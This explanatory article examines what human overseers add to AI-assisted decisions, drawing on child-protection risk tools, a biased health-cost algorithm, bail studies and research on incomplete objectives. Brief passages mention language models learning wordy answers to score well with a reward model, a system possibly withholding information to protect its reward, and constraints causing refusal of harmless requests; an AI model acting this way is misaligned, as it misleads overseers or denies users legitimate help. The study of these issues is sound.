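# What human oversight of AI decisions requires beyond formal objectives: judgement, tacit knowledge and accountability

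## What it means for a person to oversee an AI decision

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the supervision of an AI system by people who can step in and change its output or effects. It is needed wherever an organisation uses software to help make decisions about individuals, such as which prisoner gets parole, which applicant gets an interview or which family an investigator visits. Engineers, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers study the subject. The European Union's AI Act now requires oversight for systems classed as high-risk.

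Engineers build AI systems to do well on a quantity that somebody has written down, such as the accuracy of a prediction. An agency then asks a person to oversee the result, but often does not say what that person should add to what the system already does.

### How an AI-assisted decision comes about

Child protection in the United States is a well-documented example. Agencies receive about four million calls a year alleging abuse or neglect, and they cannot visit every family. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a large Colorado county. A hotline worker there writes down the caller's allegations, and a team of about five social workers usually reviews the report the next weekday morning. The team sends an investigator in roughly 30 percent of cases. Some of the other families get a visit offering voluntary services, or a call from the police. Families that nobody contacts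 often never learn that anyone reported them.

At that meeting the team can consult a predictive tool. The tool's inputs are several hundred items from state records, covering demographics (but not race, ethnicity or disability), household members' past contact with child protection, and their use of social services. The inputs do not include the caller's new allegation, because the text of new reports never reaches the state servers on which the tool runs.

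The tool also has a formal objective, the quantity its designers built it to maximise or minimise. They took about 500,000 reports on children from 2010 to 2014 and looked up whether the agency had placed each child in foster care within two years. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard model that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability *p*. For each child, the error is −log *p* if the placement happened and −log(1 − *p*) if it did not, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large error. Fitting the model means finding the weights that minimise the total error plus a penalty that pushes the weights of less useful inputs to zero. Foster care placement is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the child's safety, which is what people care about. The designers chose it because it was one of the firmer signs of serious concern in the agency's files.

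The team sees a single score from 1 to 20 that ranks the case against others. A child with a score of 1 has a predicted chance of removal below 0.5 percent. The figure is 14 percent at a score of 15 and 48 percent at 20, so even at the highest score removal is slightly less likely than not. The model reaches 0.76 on a common measure of ranking accuracy. This means that if one picks at random a child whom the agency later removed and a child whom it did not, the model gives the first child the higher predicted risk about 76 times in 100.

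A team then decides whether to investigate. Someone reads the caller's account aloud, a team member (typically the supervisor) looks up the score, and the team talks until everyone agrees. The members know what information the tool uses but get no explanation of why a particular score is high or low. The score also doesn't settle the decision. State law requires an investigation when a caller makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history with the agency. A child with a long history will probably score high, but the team should still not investigate if the new allegation falls short of the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

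Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a similar tool since August 2016. The tool is appealing because call workers have access to hundreds of pieces of data on the people in a report, more than anyone can use systematically, and it condenses them into one number (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). County guidelines strongly encourage staff to investigate the highest-scoring cases, so the score works as a recommendation. A human decision that departs from the system's recommendation is an override. Staff can override because they have discretion, the authority to decide a case on its merits where rules or scores do not dictate the answer. The county's human services department notes that Pennsylvania law lets the county investigate or dismiss reports of this class (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The county's public description of the tool, *Allegheny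 Family Screening Tool*, presents the score as a support for professional judgement, not a replacement for it.

### The hotline case

The following case is invented, but the tool in it resembles the two real ones. Someone worried about a child calls a county's child-protection hotline. The county's tool, trained to predict removal into foster care within two years, gives the family a score of 4 out of 20. But the caller tells the call taker that a new adult moved into the home this week. A team must decide by noon whether to investigate, and a supervisor must sign the decision.

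The score of 4 may be a sound estimate for the household described in the records, but a new adult has since joined the household, and none of the inputs reflect that. A low score favours closing the call without a visit but doesn't require it, so sending an investigator would amount to an override. That override may or may not be a good one, since the new adult might be a danger to the child or a grandmother who has come to help.

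Some real call screeners in Allegheny County worried about this sort of gap. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019) records that they lacked confidence in the tool because they thought it could not take a family's individual circumstances into account. Their example, which pointed the opposite way from the hotline case, was that a family might already be receiving services that were making things better.

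### Monitoring, intervening and reducing harm

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task to a sufficient degree. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Their oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. The framework came out of a summer 2025 meeting of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars.

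That last clause makes the definition demanding. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses a less demanding one, which defines oversight as supervision by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence the system or its effects. The hotline supervisor meets this definition just by holding the job. Under the Dagstuhl definition, the supervisor's oversight is effective only if their presence makes some difference to what happens to children and families, which only evidence about outcomes can show.

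In this framework, monitoring resembles detecting a faint signal. The overseer (the person assigned to monitor the system or review its outputs, with power to intervene) looks for cues that something is wrong until the evidence is strong enough to act on. The cue must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. In the hotline case, only the call taker has the one cue that matters. If the call taker leaves the new adult out of the notes, the team has nothing to detect. To intervene, the overseer also needs authority, skill and willingness, and some useful action must be feasible before noon.

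Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways in which oversight can reduce harm, each harder to achieve than the last. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Such handovers happen in ordinary work. Grimon and Mills report that in the Colorado trial, for 11 percent of the children in the group with access to the tool, the score was temporarily unavailable when teams tried to look it up, so they had to decide without it.

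Error detection demands more of the overseer, who has to recognise that a particular output is inadequate even though the system is running normally, and decide whether to override it. The hotline team does this if it sees that the score of 4 reflects last week's household. The most ambitious level is synergy, where people follow the system when it is right and depart from it when it is wrong, well enough that the two together outperform either alone. Researchers also call this complementarity. It requires the team to leave good scores alone as well as catch bad ones, because unnecessary overrides also cause harm. A single well-judged override therefore demonstrates error detection at most, since synergy can be seen only over many cases.

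Oversight can also look across many cases at once. Gaube and colleagues distinguish a task, such as a radiologist reading a scan with an AI tool, from the oversight of that task, and they divide oversight by what the overseer monitors. In a hospital, a senior radiologist may correct individual reports as they come in, a developer may look for a decline in the tool's accuracy over months, and a compliance officer may check whether the hospital is meeting its legal obligations. The hotline county could employ an analyst who reviews a year of scores and finds that the tool regularly misses changes in who lives with a child. The analyst would not help the family whose case is due at noon, but might improve the tool for later families.

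### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of oversight rely heavily on the phrase "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; to the debate on autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where people's labels and feedback help to train a model. With AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, these quite different jobs increasingly fall to the ordinary user, who has to approve the agent's actions while trying to get something done.

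The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines listed human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual meanings: a person in the loop approves each decision, while a person on the loop watches a running process and steps in on exceptions. Someone "over" the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Approving every case gives the strongest control, but it is slow and tends to become rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Watching for exceptions depends on sustained attention, and reviewing overall performance reveals harm to an individual only late.

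"In the loop" and "on the loop" are spatial metaphors, and two people can agree on the metaphor while picturing different arrangements. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) instead defines the terms by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces a decision by default and the person can prevent, modify or override it. Baum and Laux call the first role constitutive and compare it to a gate, and they call the second corrective and compare it to a switch.

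At the fifth level of an established scale of automation, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the sixth, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux see this as a change in the kind of role the human has, although the scale treats it as one more step towards machine authority. If the human falls asleep, the system at level six still acts, whereas the one at level five does nothing.

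By this test the hotline team is in the loop, because no case is investigated or closed without its decision. The supervisor is also in the loop, because a case cannot proceed without the supervisor's signature, however routine signing has become. But Baum and Laux hold that oversight is a corrective role, for which a person must be prepared and able to monitor and intervene. Someone who has to click "approve" on every case and does so without looking is in the loop but is not overseeing anything. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses the same distinction in a study of tutors who review records of students' chats with an AI system and give feedback on its answers.

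Whether the hotline supervisor can be an overseer depends on which process one has in mind. The tool produces its 4 whatever the supervisor does, and the supervisor can set that number aside, so their role there is corrective. The decision to investigate cannot take effect without the supervisor's signature, so their role in that decision is constitutive. Baum and Laux consider it permissible but risky for one person to hold both roles, because someone who helps to run a process may lack the distance to judge it. They recommend a second, independent overseer at another level of the organisation, or a design that shows the person where their judgement departs from independent benchmarks.

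### What the person may add

In the hotline case, people might bring four things to the decision that the score does not provide. The call taker can add context, in this case that the household changed this week. An experienced screener may also have tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words or rules, and may hear something in the caller's hesitation that the form does not record. The team has to weigh values that the score does not settle, such as how much intrusion into a possibly blameless family is acceptable to protect a child who may be in danger. By signing, the supervisor becomes accountable, which means having to explain the decision to others who can question it and impose consequences.

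The main doubt about human oversight is that people often make worse decisions than the systems they check. Sterz and colleagues note in their review of the criticism that people let wrong outputs through. People also override accurate ones. Developers build many of these systems in the hope that they will outperform human experts, who then end up supervising them.

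## Why a formal objective leaves part of the decision out

Designers of a decision tool usually start from a goal that people can state only loosely, such as keeping children safe. A model can't be fitted to a goal stated that way, so the designers choose a proxy that they can count in the records. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that a model cannot distinguish a proxy from the task it approximates. In the hotline case, the designers chose removal into foster care and fitted the tool only to recorded removals, so predicting removals is its whole task.

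Anything the proxy, removal from the home, leaves out has no effect on the model's weights. If a child suffers at home for years but the agency never removes them, that child has the same label in the training data as one who was never in danger. The distress an investigation causes a blameless family is also left out. A more accurate model would fix neither omission, because it would only predict removals more accurately. The omissions affect families when a county investigates calls with high scores and closes those with low ones.

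### Cost as a stand-in for need

A well-known example comes from American health care. Health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so the systems use commercial software to help pick the patients. Medical need is hard to measure, but billing records show what each patient cost, so developers often train the software to predict future spending. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* recounts a 2019 analysis of one such tool by Obermeyer and colleagues. Because access to health care is unequal, white patients were more likely to seek treatment than equally sick Black patients, and so they cost more. The tool therefore gave Black patients lower scores than white patients with the same level of need, which made them less likely to get a place.

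*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the tool predicted costs equally well for both groups. A check of how accurately it predicted costs would therefore have found nothing wrong. Yet *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* cites an estimate by Obermeyer and colleagues that correcting the problem would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

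These figures come from a single algorithm at one academic medical centre, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports the researchers' warning that they may not apply elsewhere. Nor do they show how common such errors are. But an omission of this kind can be repaired. Obermeyer and colleagues developed a corrected version that predicted need more directly, which made the tool both fairer and more accurate. A doctor might have suspected that a patient was sicker than a low score suggested, but one score that is too low looks like ordinary error. To find the pattern, somebody had to compare many patients' scores with something other than their bills.

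### Contracts with gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that even designers who choose a proxy carefully will leave gaps, for reasons that economists and lawyers know from studying contracts. Ideally, someone hiring a worker would write a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that specifies the worker's reward for every action in every state of the world. The equivalent for a machine is a reward function, which assigns a value to every action in every situation. Real contracts fall far short of the ideal. Even a seemingly complete agreement, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

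Most of the reasons contracts have gaps also apply to reward functions. Designers cannot think of every situation, and at some point trying to cover more is not worth the effort. Just as a contract cannot usefully depend on an event that no court could verify, a designer cannot reward a quality that no known method can teach a system to recognise. Gaps may also be deliberate. The parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate once they know more, or expect a judge to settle what they left open. AI designers can likewise plan to revise a reward later or leave certain questions to a third party.

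Law and custom fill many of the gaps in human contracts with unwritten obligations, which lawyers call implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. Someone later puts a vase in its path. The robot ignores the vase and may well break it, because its reward depends only on the boxes. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase, even though their contract doesn't mention it, because they know they might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed.

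Working out an implied term takes judgement, which a general rule against disturbing things would not replace. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the vase does not matter. If the vase is sacred to those patients, and they believe that breaking it will make their recovery less likely, it matters again. A worker who cannot decide can ask the employer, and both can go to a lawyer or a court.

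Some features of contracts do not carry over well to machines. People bargain, and one party may keep quiet about a gap because mentioning it would give something away. Machines and their designers do not bargain over a reward function in this way, although Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield allow that a more advanced system might withhold information to protect its current reward. Penalties are also hard to transfer, because a robot has no wages or reputation to lose. As a substitute for shame, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the system could predict whether a community would judge an action wrongful and, if so, count that as a loss. Most importantly, the worker already belongs to a community whose norms they can read, while engineers would have to build that ability into the robot.

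Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want engineers to do that. Until they succeed, an overseer can supply the implied terms. If someone mentions the new adult, a competent supervisor in the hotline county doesn't need a written rule to understand that a score calculated for last week's household may be out of date.

*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies the comparison with contracts to large language models but warns against taking it literally. The comparison suggests that two clearly defined parties have an agreement that only needs completing, which draws attention away from who gets to write the terms. The families in a child-protection database never agreed to any terms, and a more complete objective would not change that.

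### When the omitted part gets worse

An incomplete objective does not always do harm. If a county's tool ignores the weather, nobody suffers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which an omission becomes harmful. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the objective given to the system mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The system keeps changing the world until that objective is as high as it can go.

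Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. To see why, suppose the process has settled while some omitted attribute is still above its minimum. The system could then get a higher proxy value by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes, so the process had not settled.

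For example, an office might have 10 units of staff effort to divide between speed and care. The true value of its work is the square root of the units spent on speed plus the square root of the units spent on care, so the first few units of each are worth the most. Management measures only speed.

| Units on speed | Units on care | Measured value (√speed) | True value (√speed + √care) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
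| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

An even split gives the highest true value, 4.47. Optimising speed alone moves all the effort there, and the true value falls to 3.16. But if the office starts with 2 units on speed, shifting effort towards speed raises the true value until the split is even. After that, the measured value keeps rising while the true value falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find a similar curve in their example of a content recommendation system. The person values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the objective includes only the first two. Overall value rises at first, levels off and then drops. An early evaluation of such a system could therefore show a real benefit and still be a poor guide to the effects of further optimisation.

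A second theorem gives conditions under which the true value falls without limit. Roughly, any change to the world, if taken far enough, must become impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere. The office does not meet the second condition because care cannot go below zero. The lowest true value that pursuing speed can produce is therefore 3.16, which is bad but not disastrous.

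Both theorems assume a system that strongly optimizes its objective. A risk score doesn't optimize anything by itself, so the theorems apply to the hotline tool only indirectly, through how the county uses the score. Investigators' visits are scarce, much like the units of effort. If the county sent every visit to the families with the highest predicted chance of removal, a family in serious trouble of a kind that rarely leads to removal would get none. Staff with discretion can prevent this. A county that made the score binding would come much closer to meeting the theorems' conditions.

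Economists have long known of this problem in employment. Holmström and Milgrom, cited by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, showed that an employer may do better to weaken the reward for an easily measured task if a strong reward would draw effort away from a task that is harder to measure. For example, a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores. The office might likewise do better with no speed target.

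Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two other remedies. One is to prevent the system from changing the attributes the objective omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard when nobody has a list of those attributes, and in the office, where all 10 units are already in use, it would rule out any change. The other is for a person to update the objective regularly, choosing the attributes that matter most at that moment. With 2 units on speed and 8 on care, a little more speed is worth about twice as much as the same amount of care. The manager can tell the staff to work faster, then check again later and tell them to stop speeding up when speed and care have 5 units each.

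The manager in this version only has to recognise whether speed or care needs more attention in the current situation. This is much easier than writing down the full formula for true value, and it accurately describes one useful job for an overseer. The guarantee holds only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for the person to keep up. It also depends on the person judging correctly which attribute matters most.

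### Judging people on one of their aims

An incomplete objective can also distort the comparison between a system and the people it might replace. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions, in which judges choose whether to jail or release a defendant before trial. The decision depends on predicting what the defendant would do if released, which makes it a natural task for machine learning. But comparing the algorithm with judges is difficult, partly because researchers can see whether a defendant committed a crime only if a judge released them. Judges may also care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts, and may be especially concerned about violent crime or racial inequity.

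Kleinberg and colleagues call the resulting error omitted-payoff bias. A payoff here is anything the decision-maker is trying to achieve. If researchers measure only one payoff, a judge who gives up some of it to achieve another will appear to make mistakes. In the office example, staff who divide their effort evenly get a measured value of 2.24, and a system that puts everything into speed gets 3.16. The system looks about 40 percent better, although the staff's work is worth more by the true measure.

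Defenders of human judgement could use this argument to explain away any unfavourable result. Kleinberg and colleagues instead tested whether the algorithm's advantage survived when they took such other aims into account, and concluded that the potential gains were still large. An overseer must also have the authority to pursue an additional aim. In some bail systems, judges may consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, so a judge there who detains a defendant for refusing to admit guilt is pursuing an aim that the law excludes.

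In child protection, the law sometimes adds an aim instead. The Colorado team, for example, had to investigate any clear allegation of sexual abuse. If the child stayed at home afterwards, a researcher who scored the team only on predicting removals would count the investigation as an error. To compare the team fairly with the tool, the researcher would first have to find out what the team was supposed to achieve.

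### Putting more into the objective

Designers can add explicit rules to cover what an objective omits, but LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, argue that a system optimising under such rules tends to end up at the edge of what they allow, as a profit-maximising company may do whatever is barely legal. They can prove this for linear problems but acknowledge that it does not hold in general. They think designers do better to let a system learn complicated standards from examples. They cite Google's machine translation, which went from clumsy to nearly fluent English with the move to deep learning, although nobody had written down the rules of fluent translation.

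Their argument counts against the idea that machines can never acquire knowledge that people cannot put into words. It is less clear how far translation resembles the decisions that need oversight. Most readers would agree that an enormous number of existing translations are correct, whereas experienced social workers may disagree about whether a particular visit was justified.

Developers of language models already learn objectives from examples of human judgement. In the usual method, described by Stanczak and colleagues, the system produces two answers to the same request and an evaluator picks the better one. Developers then build a reward model that gives each answer a score *r*. They assume that the probability of preferring answer 1 is exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)), so equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about a 73 percent chance that the evaluator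 prefers the higher-scoring answer. They fit the model by finding scores that make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible, then train the system to produce answers that score highly.

When a reward is learned from evaluators' choices, they can recognise a good answer without having to say what makes it good. But the learned reward is still a proxy. It reflects the situations the evaluators saw and may fail in others. Stanczak and colleagues mention models that learned to give wordy answers because these scored well, whether or not they helped anyone. The data also leave out the evaluators' reasons. If one evaluator preferred an answer because it was true and another because it was polite, their choices are recorded identically.

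Written principles keep some of those reasons visible. In a method called constitutional AI, developers give a model a short list of principles, and the model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit them. The developers then use the results as training examples. Anyone can read the principles and object to them, and the method needs far fewer human judgements about individual answers. But somebody still has to interpret the principles, because what counts as "harmful bias" depends on the circumstances and two principles may conflict.

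Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, propose building more of that interpretation into the system. They argue that many failures of advanced AI systems come from pursuing the wrong objective for the situation, even when the system is capable of pursuing the right one. Their system would first work out which objectives apply in the context, whose interests count and which requirements are fixed constraints. It would then discard every action that breaks a constraint and choose the best of the rest. The possible actions would include asking for clarification, refusing and passing the case to a person. They call the ability to do this reliably "operational judgment" and define it only by behaviour, without claiming that the system has human moral understanding.

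A simple proof by Zhou and colleagues shows why context has to come first. Suppose the tool gives two hotline calls identical scores. One caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, so the law requires an investigation, and the other reports something minor. Any rule that sees only the scores must treat the calls alike, whatever weights it uses, so it gets at least one of them wrong. A designer can solve this by adding the type of allegation to the inputs, and Zhou and colleagues likewise treat the problem as one that better inputs can solve. A single number can still work, but only if the designer has represented whatever triggers a constraint such as the legal duty to investigate. The proof does not address whether a weighted sum can adequately represent competing values.

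They also give a test for when a single number is good enough. Its ranking of the possible actions must closely match a human or institutional judgement, acting on it must rarely break a constraint, and both must remain roughly true under deliberately difficult conditions. A county could apply this test to its own tool, but it would need a trustworthy judgement to compare the tool with, so it would still rely on people's judgement to decide whether the system can work without that judgement.

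The proposal is a framework without a complete algorithm or trial results. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the component that classifies the system's situation could itself become an unreliable proxy, and that overly broad constraints would make the system refuse harmless requests. They leave open who has the authority to set the objectives and how the people affected could contest them. Even a system that worked as intended could not respond to private information, such as the call taker's knowledge of the new adult, unless someone entered it.

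### Three readings of "cannot be encoded"

People who defend human oversight often say that some part of a decision cannot be encoded. They may mean that designers have not encoded it yet, that encoding it would take too much work or money, or that nobody could encode it even in principle.

Some information is missing from a tool only because it is "not encoded yet." This was true of the health tool before its developers had a better measure of need, and it is true of the new allegations missing from the Colorado tool's inputs. An overseer who makes up for such an omission does something valuable, but an engineer might make that contribution unnecessary next year. For example, if the hotline county added a field for recent changes in the household, the tool could have the same information about the new adult as the supervisor.

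"Not encodable at acceptable cost" covers the rare contingencies that the parties to a contract sensibly leave for later. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, formalise this reading. They treat the objective as a message from a designer to a system and prove that, under certain conditions, a safe fixed objective based on outcomes would have to carry an impractically large number of bits of information about the designer's real preferences. Learning the objective from human choices does not avoid the problem, because the people making the choices have to supply the same information.

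Their result concerns extremely capable systems that can search a vast range of strategies. In the same model, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting a system's capability by the right amount produces good outcomes. The result is therefore no reason to worry about a county's logistic regression. For ordinary tools, the argument from cost is that recording every unusual family circumstance in advance may cost more than having someone look at the unusual cases when they arise. This can change as data become cheaper, and a fair comparison also includes the overseer's salary and mistakes.

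"Not encodable in principle" is a much stronger claim, because a gap would remain even with unlimited data and effort. Neither Marklund and colleagues nor Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell establish it. Both assume that a true measure of value exists and study what happens when the system receives only part of it. Arguing that a gap is permanent requires showing either that no such measure exists, perhaps because people's values do not fit on a common scale, or that having the measure would not be enough. Accountability is a plausible example of the second. Even if the hotline county had a perfect rule for when to investigate, a parent challenging a visit would still need a person who could explain the decision and face consequences if it was wrong.

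## Context and situational awareness

Psychologists have discussed problems like that of the new adult in the hotline case since the 1950s. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether clinicians predict people's behaviour better than formulas do. In nearly all the studies he reviewed, the formula did at least as well. But he also described a case in which nobody should follow the formula. It predicts that a man will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg.

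The formula fails here because broken legs are rare. Designers use past cases to decide how much weight an input deserves, and years of records about cinema visits might contain one broken leg or none. Adding a column for broken legs would not help much. In a model like Colorado's, the penalty on less useful inputs would probably remove it.

A person on the spot can have other kinds of private information. They may know that something has changed since the agency collected its data, as the call taker does in the hotline case, or notice that the system itself has gone wrong.

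### Too many broken legs

Meehl warned clinicians against overruling formulas freely, because people see broken legs too often and this can do damage. As an invented example, suppose the formula predicts a cinema visit on each of 1,000 evenings, and the man goes on 900 of them. On 10 of the evenings when he stays at home, he has a broken leg. A friend who overrules the formula on exactly those 10 evenings raises correct predictions from 900 to 910.

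Now suppose the friend also overrules the prediction on 50 evenings when the man merely looks tired, and tiredness makes no difference to whether he goes out. He still goes out on about 45 of those evenings. The friend has now corrected 15 predictions and made 45 correct ones wrong, so the number of correct predictions falls to 870, even though the friend caught every broken leg.

A broken leg justifies an override because it is certain and almost rules out the predicted outcome. The report of a new adult meets neither condition, since the caller could be mistaken and the adult could be harmless. It is therefore a better reason to ask another question than to override the score straight away. The call taker could ask who the adult is and whether they look after the child alone. This takes a few minutes, and the team would learn much more from the answers than from the fact that someone has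 moved in.

### Endsley's three levels

Knowing which question to ask requires situational awareness. In an influential 1995 account, Mica Endsley, an American engineer known for her research on pilots, divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant things in one's surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next.

In the hotline case, perception means hearing the caller mention the new adult and recording it. Understanding means realising that the score is now out of date. A team that knows about both the new adult and the score can still fail at this level if it treats the 4 as a current assessment of the family. Projection means considering what could happen in the coming days. If the mother works nights, the new adult may soon be alone with the child, and if the team closes the call, the county may hear nothing more until somebody else rings.

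Each level depends on the one before it. In a hotline team, different people may be responsible for different levels, because the call taker hears the caller and the supervisor has to think ahead to the next week. Pilots usually find out quickly whether their projections were right, but the team may never learn what happened to a child whose case it closed.

The overseer also has to be aware of the tool. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) says that knowing an AI system's status, its current and projected performance, and what information it has is critical for oversight. For the hotline supervisor, this means checking that the tool ran properly, knowing that its inputs stop at last week's records, and expecting it to have the same weakness with the next family whose circumstances have just changed. Most of this knowledge has nothing to do with children, so an excellent social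 worker might lack it.

### When the tool showed the wrong scores

A fault in Allegheny County's tool gave researchers a rare chance to see whether people depart from a system that has failed. For some time after the county introduced the tool in August 2016, its database queries wrongly returned zero for some inputs, such as counts of past events, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low, though most were correct or close. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the researchers recalculated what each score should have been and compared the displayed and corrected scores with call workers' decisions up to December 2017. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, because workers had no choice in those cases.

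The workers did use the tool. After it arrived, they still investigated about 45 percent of calls, but they chose different ones. Among the calls that the tool would have placed in its highest-risk group if it had worked correctly, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

At that time, calls with a predicted risk of removal of 18 or more out of 20 received a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close them. Workers investigated 66 percent of all calls with this label, but only 57 percent of those that had received it because of the fault. The 66 percent includes the mistakenly labelled calls, so the difference between correctly and mistakenly labelled calls was larger than nine points.

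The difference was larger when the tool understated the risk. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30 percent of the rest. Social workers then opened a case for the family in more than half of the investigated calls in the first group and 15 percent in the second, which suggests that many of the extra investigations found real problems.

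Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the highest range of scores, the researchers found no comparable drop in investigations when the tool exaggerated the risk. An investigation rate of 57 percent is also still high for families whom the tool had wrongly labelled, although some of them probably had fairly high correct scores. In Maryland, by contrast, judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations tended to discount those that were too high but follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. A person who catches a system's errors in one direction may therefore miss them in the other.

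The researchers were looking for automation bias, the tendency to act on a system's output, or on the absence of one, despite contrary evidence. They found much less of it than they would expect if workers had followed the tool blindly. But the study doesn't show that anyone realised the tool was broken, because a worker who read an alarming file and decided to investigate would produce the same result without giving the score much thought.

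It also doesn't show that the workers knew something a properly working tool would have missed. The researchers judged the workers mainly against the corrected score, and the workers could see the correct information in the county's records. They may have done by hand what the software should have done. This is still a valuable safeguard, but it differs from knowing about a broken leg.

All the evidence is retrospective, because it would be unethical to show hotline staff false scores as an experiment. The researchers therefore could not vary the conditions to see which ones mattered. They suspect it helped that these workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and they ask whether people hired later would do as well. The study also could not establish whether the decisions made children safer, which would require a randomised trial like the one Colorado ran.

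### Context that the scores miss

Allegheny's call screeners complained that the tool could not take a family's circumstances into account, but they also had trouble finding out what it did take into account. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) summarises a study by Kawakami and colleagues in which the screeners had received very little information about how the tool worked and found some of its scores baffling. The screeners made a game of working out together how it behaved. Their lack of information matters because someone who doesn't know a tool's inputs can't tell whether those inputs already include the facts they know.

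Saxena and Guha also describe an analysis by Gerchick and colleagues, who objected that the tool combined risk across a whole household, so a family could become "risky by association" because of one member's past. A screener who learned from the caller that this person had moved out would have a good reason to discount the score.

Saxena and Guha spent two years studying a child welfare agency where caseworkers collected information about families and fed it into algorithms. When the tools disrupted the agency's procedures, the caseworkers had to do extra work to repair the damage. The inputs to such systems often begin as one person's decision about what to write down or which box to tick.

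Researchers can measure how much of what caseworkers write in their notes is lost on a standard form. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) used older records from Washington State, where caseworkers had filled in a standard risk form and also written notes about the same families. Earlier researchers had read 2,000 cases and scored the risks described in the notes. Saxena and colleagues could then count how often the notes described at least a moderate risk while the form showed none.

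| Risk described in the notes | Share of those cases marked "no risk" on the form |
| --- | --- |
| Unsafe home environment | 31.5% |
| Economic stress or hardship | 27.2% |
| Medical evidence of sexual abuse | 25.0% |
| No basic resources | 22.6% |
| Medical evidence of physical injury | 9.5% |
| Medical evidence of medical neglect | 3.7% |

An algorithm trained only on the forms would learn that many of these homes were safe. But the notes are not always more reliable, since the same caseworker usually produced both and may have written the notes later from memory. The forms also sometimes recorded more risk than the notes did. In 45 percent of the cases where the notes indicated that a child could protect themselves, the form recorded at least a moderate risk that they could not. Both records can be right, for example when a form records past abuse and the notes explain that the mother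 has since made the child safe.

The forms also contained a good deal of the caseworkers' opinion. When Saxena and colleagues built a model to predict the overall risk rating, one of the strongest predictors was the caseworker's impression of how well the parent cooperated with the agency. That impression describes how the parent reacted to being investigated more than how safe the child was. A parent who is frightened of losing a child may be uncooperative, and adding more of the caseworker's context to the data would not necessarily correct a bad impression of that parent.

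### Systems that can read and listen

Meehl's formula could only use the inputs its designers had chosen. A current language model can use other facts too, even rare ones. If told that a man has broken his leg, it can predict that he will stay at home without having seen any records of his cinema visits, because it has learned about broken legs from ordinary text. Developers can also connect the model to speech recognition, so that it can use the call itself, and to software that searches an agency's files.

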